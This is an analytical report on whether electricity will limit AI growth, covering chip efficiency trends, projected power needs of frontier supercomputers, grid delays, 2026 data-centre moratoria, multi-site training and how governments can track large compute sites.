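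Inference efficiency can improve faster than memory bandwidth, which Del Sozzo and colleagues found grew slowly between 2007 and 2025. A larger memory holds more conversations at once, and faster links allow several chips to share one model. The timing may also matter. Epoch AI found that the performance buyers got per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as they moved to Blackwell chips. If inference efficiency also improves in bursts, one good year is weak evidence of the long-run rate.

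A direct measure would count the work done and the electricity used. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* comes closer by replaying real coding sessions on the hardware being tested, including long conversations, waits while tools run and chances to reuse the KV cache. To get the main result, agents per megawatt, Artificial Analysis finds the largest number of agents a system can run at once while still giving each one its first token and later output quickly enough, then divides that number by the measured power. A system that ran 500 agents on 0.1 MW would score 5,000.

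The result depends on the speed targets. A system that must answer each agent faster can group fewer requests together, so it usually supports fewer agents per megawatt. The result also depends on software, since better cache management can raise the score of the same chip. To get a yearly rate that can be compared with 1.34, researchers would need results for several generations of chips running the same model to the same targets, and they would need to separate out the effect of newer software.

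## Does slow efficiency growth make electricity the limit on AI?

A site with a fixed power supply that always used the newest chips would double its performance in about 28 months, while the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months.

### The power a 2030 machine would need

Colossus needed about 300 MW in March 2025. If performance keeps growing 2.54x a year, the leading machine of June 2030 will be about 133 times as fast as Colossus. If efficiency grows 1.34x a year, it will improve by a factor of 4.7 over those five and a quarter years. The machine would then need nearly 29 times as much power as Colossus, or about 8.6 GW.

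To illustrate, the table repeats the calculation for two other efficiency rates. Its last column shows when the leading machine would need 7 GW, roughly the capacity of the largest American power plant (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*).

| Efficiency growth per year | Efficiency gain by June 2030 | Power needed in June 2030 | Date of reaching 7 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26× | 3.4× | 12 GW | Autumn 2029 |
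| 1.34× | 4.7× | 8.6 GW | Early 2030 |
| 1.51× | 8.7× | 4.6 GW | Spring 2031 |

Every row uses the 16-bit growth in performance, although the efficiency rates of 1.26 and 1.51 come from other precisions. Extending the measured growth in power, 1.95x a year, avoids this mismatch and gives about 10 GW in 2030. The choice of efficiency rate changes the 2030 figure a lot, but it changes the date of reaching 7 GW by only about a year and a half.

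Pilz and colleagues forecast that the leading system in June 2030 would need 9 GW, two million chips and $200 billion of hardware. They thought the industry could get the chips and the money. If chip production grows 1.3x to 2x a year, factories would make between 7 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030, so two million would be 1–27% of that year's output. The buildings would cost about another $90 billion, but Amazon's cloud division alone planned to spend more than $100 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

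Pilz and colleagues concluded that power would probably limit growth before chips or money did. They considered 2 GW in 2028 feasible, but they expected a 9 GW site to run into permit problems, equipment shortages and local opposition. Nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and no known industrial site used even several gigawatts.

Their forecast also assumes that training runs keep getting 1.4x longer each year, which would make the largest run of 2030 last about 16 months. If developers stop lengthening their runs, supercomputers will have to grow even faster for training compute to stay on trend.

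For June 2026, its first checkpoint, the extrapolation gave 600 MW and 500,000 H100-equivalents. By that spring, Amazon's New Carlisle site had about 700,000 H100-equivalents and needed roughly 1.1 GW. (The forecast counts H100-equivalents at 16 bits and the site figure at 8 bits, but the two counts agree for chips that, like the H100, run twice as fast at 8 bits.) The site therefore exceeded the forecast by about 40% in computing and 80% in power. Even the faster growth rate for company-owned machines would have given only about 790 MW. This comparison may slightly overstate the site's lead, because a campus may not work as a single training cluster, but a shortage of power clearly had not held the largest site below the trend by mid-2026.

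### Generation and delivery

The United States has a lot of generating capacity that it seldom uses, because utilities build enough to meet peak demand. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the example of Maryland's Rock Springs gas plant, which has about 800 MW to spare and generates only 2% of what it could in a year. It also cites an estimate that the grid could supply another 76 GW if new data centres cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year, when demand peaks. That would be enough to power eight 9 GW machines, but the capacity is scattered across the country.

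Getting the electricity to a particular site is the harder problem. According to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, the main constraint is the queue for grid connections. Before anything large connects, the grid operator has to study how it would change the flow of power and whether the network needs upgrades. The median wait for a power plant has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. Epoch AI gives a similar figure for connection requests above 200 MW. At the central rate in the table, the power needed by the leading machine would grow almost 19-fold in 55 months.

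Very large sites face further obstacles. America's highest-capacity transmission lines carry only 6–7 GW over long distances. Utilities also hesitate to build for one enormous customer, since they could be left with the cost if demand for AI fell or the customer went bankrupt. In 2024 the head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said some sites could readily take 1 GW but 5 GW would need some work.

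Companies can avoid the queue by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines. This is much faster. Ostrovsky notes that xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. But a site that generates gigawatts needs a large gas pipeline. As of October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid power.

### Why builders may find the power anyway

Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck for American AI than most people think. Ostrovsky made a similar case in July 2026, concluding that American supply will "probably" keep up with demand. Inflation-adjusted national electricity prices have stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s, which suggests that generation stopped growing because demand did. Energy is also cheap compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably pay extra for power.

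A rough calculation for Colossus supports the point about cost. Running at 300 MW all year, it would use 2.6 billion kilowatt-hours. At $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, near the bottom of the range for average American prices since 2000, that costs about $390 million a year, or $2 billion over five years. The hardware cost about $7 billion, and the building would add about $3 billion at Pilz and colleagues' figure of $10 billion per gigawatt. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the five-year total from $12 billion to $14 billion, or about a sixth. Few companies would abandon a project over that, especially if they had to wait four years for cheaper power.

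Higher prices can pay for turbines, batteries and new lines, but factories still need time to make them. The argument is also stronger for a few leading sites than for the whole industry. Ostrovsky estimates that American AI data centres could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues, compared with the 120 GW that all of American industry used on average in 2025. Anthropic expects the American AI sector to need at least 50 GW by 2028 and considers the country's energy system unprepared for such rapid growth.

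On-site gas generation also creates opposition. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, rose sharply in neighbourhoods near Colossus after xAI installed its turbines.

### The 2026 moratoria

Paying more for electricity does not help if a state refuses to approve the site. In July 2026 New York became the first state to pause permits for large data centres, for up to a year, while regulators write rules on energy, water and environmental effects. The pause covers projects above 50 MW, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the state had not attracted the largest sites.

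Texas matters far more, because about a quarter of America's planned AI construction is there. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered audits of all data centres seeking to join the state's grid and halted approvals until the audits were complete (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The order could delay about 300 large projects but does not cover many others, according to KERA News (2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*). In September, he extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). Gas turbines need air permits, so the extension makes it harder to get around the first order by generating power on site.

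Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to block new data centre permits until the legislature passed protections for residents. In an August poll, 57% of registered Texan voters opposed a data centre in their own community (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk's plans*). On election day, ten states held 41 votes on data centres, and most went in favour of restrictions or bans.

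Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, expects pauses in some of the largest markets and new rules across the country, but not the end of the boom. The 41% includes many projects that would never have gone ahead. The Texas grid's queue of large customers totals about 474 GW, according to Huxiu's *当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击* (2026), a Chinese technology site's article on what would happen to AI if America could not build data centres. The queue is roughly five times the grid's peak demand, and most of it is speculative.

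The pauses will have little effect on 2027. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, found that about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due that year in the 20 leading states was already under construction. They expect another 62.2 GW across the country in 2028, but construction had not begun on most of it. A long freeze in Texas would therefore reduce the total for 2028 and later.

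Pauses on new data centers might have less effect on the single largest machine, because a company needs only one willing state. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, with a target of 5 GW, has so far avoided the pauses, according to Huxiu. But in New Mexico, the state land office refused a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a planned 2.45 GW site.

### Splitting a training run across sites

Developers can also avoid the power limit at a single site by training one model across several sites. Epoch AI designed a 10 GW training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas plant with 300–800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km ring of optical fibre would connect them.

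The design uses data parallelism, in which every site holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of training text. Each site then calculates a gradient, the set of small changes to the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) that would improve its answers on that text. The sites combine their gradients and apply the same update. They never exchange the intermediate results of individual calculations, which would need far more communication.

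Whether a training run can be split across distant sites depends on how long the sites take to exchange gradients compared with how long they take to calculate them. Epoch AI imagined a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, the run needs about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 km of fibre. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 × 10^15 bits, which a link carrying 6 × 10^15 bits per second can send in about 190 milliseconds, so each exchange takes about 0.22 seconds. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take less than 5% longer.

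The link would have 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost only $410 million. The data centres would cost about $90 billion and the servers another $150 billion.

The weakest assumption is the batch size. Epoch AI extrapolated it from research on much smaller runs, and the AI model DeepSeek v3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. With batches that small, the model would update every 0.27 seconds, and exchanges of 0.22 seconds could lengthen the run by up to 80%. A faster network would help, but the 24 milliseconds of travel time would still add about 9%. Developers could avoid some of the delay by calculating while the data travels. However, Huxiu cites a 2026 simulation in which this overlap was much less effective over distances of tens to hundreds of kilometres.

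Companies have already tried training across sites on a smaller scale. NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes how Microsoft, Google and others are linking gigawatt-scale sites, which could let them split a 10 GW run into ten blocks. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large sites while they can get them, because long links can fail and make the engineering harder.

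Splitting a run across sites avoids having to deliver 10 GW to one place, but it doesn't reduce the total power needed, and it requires more permits. Even the smallest of the 23 sites would be six times New York's 50 MW threshold, and the design extends into Georgia, whose incoming governor plans a statewide pause. Decentralised training therefore helps more with weak transmission lines than with political opposition.

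### Progress with frozen power

Better algorithms can make up for part of a power shortage by getting the same result from less computing. Researchers measure the combined progress as effective compute, the amount of computing that older methods would have needed. With training runs of constant length, it grows by:

Growth in power × growth in hardware efficiency × growth in algorithmic efficiency

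Huxiu considers an extreme case in which every American data centre not yet under construction is cancelled. Projects already under way would still roughly double the country's capacity by about 2028, after which power would stop growing. Huxiu assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year and hardware efficiency 2x, so effective compute would then grow 6x a year, down from 12–15x today.

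With hardware efficiency growing 1.34x a year, the result is only about 4x a year. Over three years, that gives about a 65-fold increase, compared with 216-fold at 6x a year.

The lower figure is probably more accurate for 16-bit training. Huxiu got its 2x by dividing the growth in training compute, 4–5x a year, by the growth in the power used for training, 2.2–2.9x a year. But some of the growth in compute came from longer runs, which use more energy without making the hardware more efficient. Dividing the 2x by the 1.4x yearly growth in run length leaves about 1.4x, close to the measured rate for AI supercomputers.

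The algorithmic rate is even less certain. Huxiu also cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 10x a year, with a range of 2x to 50x, which includes improvements made after the main training run. Multiplying that range by the 1.34x hardware gain gives a combined gain of 2.7x to 67x a year. Algorithmic progress might also slow if power were frozen, because developers use many times as much computing on experiments as on final training runs.

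Owners would get the full hardware gain only by replacing their old chips, and existing buildings may lack the cooling and wiring that the new chips need. Better algorithms have not reduced the demand for power so far. Ostrovsky finds that larger models and growing use have outweighed the savings.

### What outsiders can track

Because efficiency grows slowly, a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to build sites that are hard to hide. These sites need permits and large power connections, and their cooling equipment shows up in satellite images. This helps governments find out who can train the most advanced models.

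Decentralised training could make tracking harder by replacing one huge site with many smaller ones. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think this fear is overstated, partly because around a dozen companies would still own the data centres. The sites would also still be large, since the smallest in Epoch AI's design would need about as much power as Colossus did in early 2025.

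Machines at a fixed level of performance are harder to track by their power use, because the power they need falls by about 25% a year. At that rate, a machine as fast as the Colossus of March 2025 would need about 65 MW by June 2030. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report the performance of their largest machines, which would reveal systems that no longer stand out by their power use.
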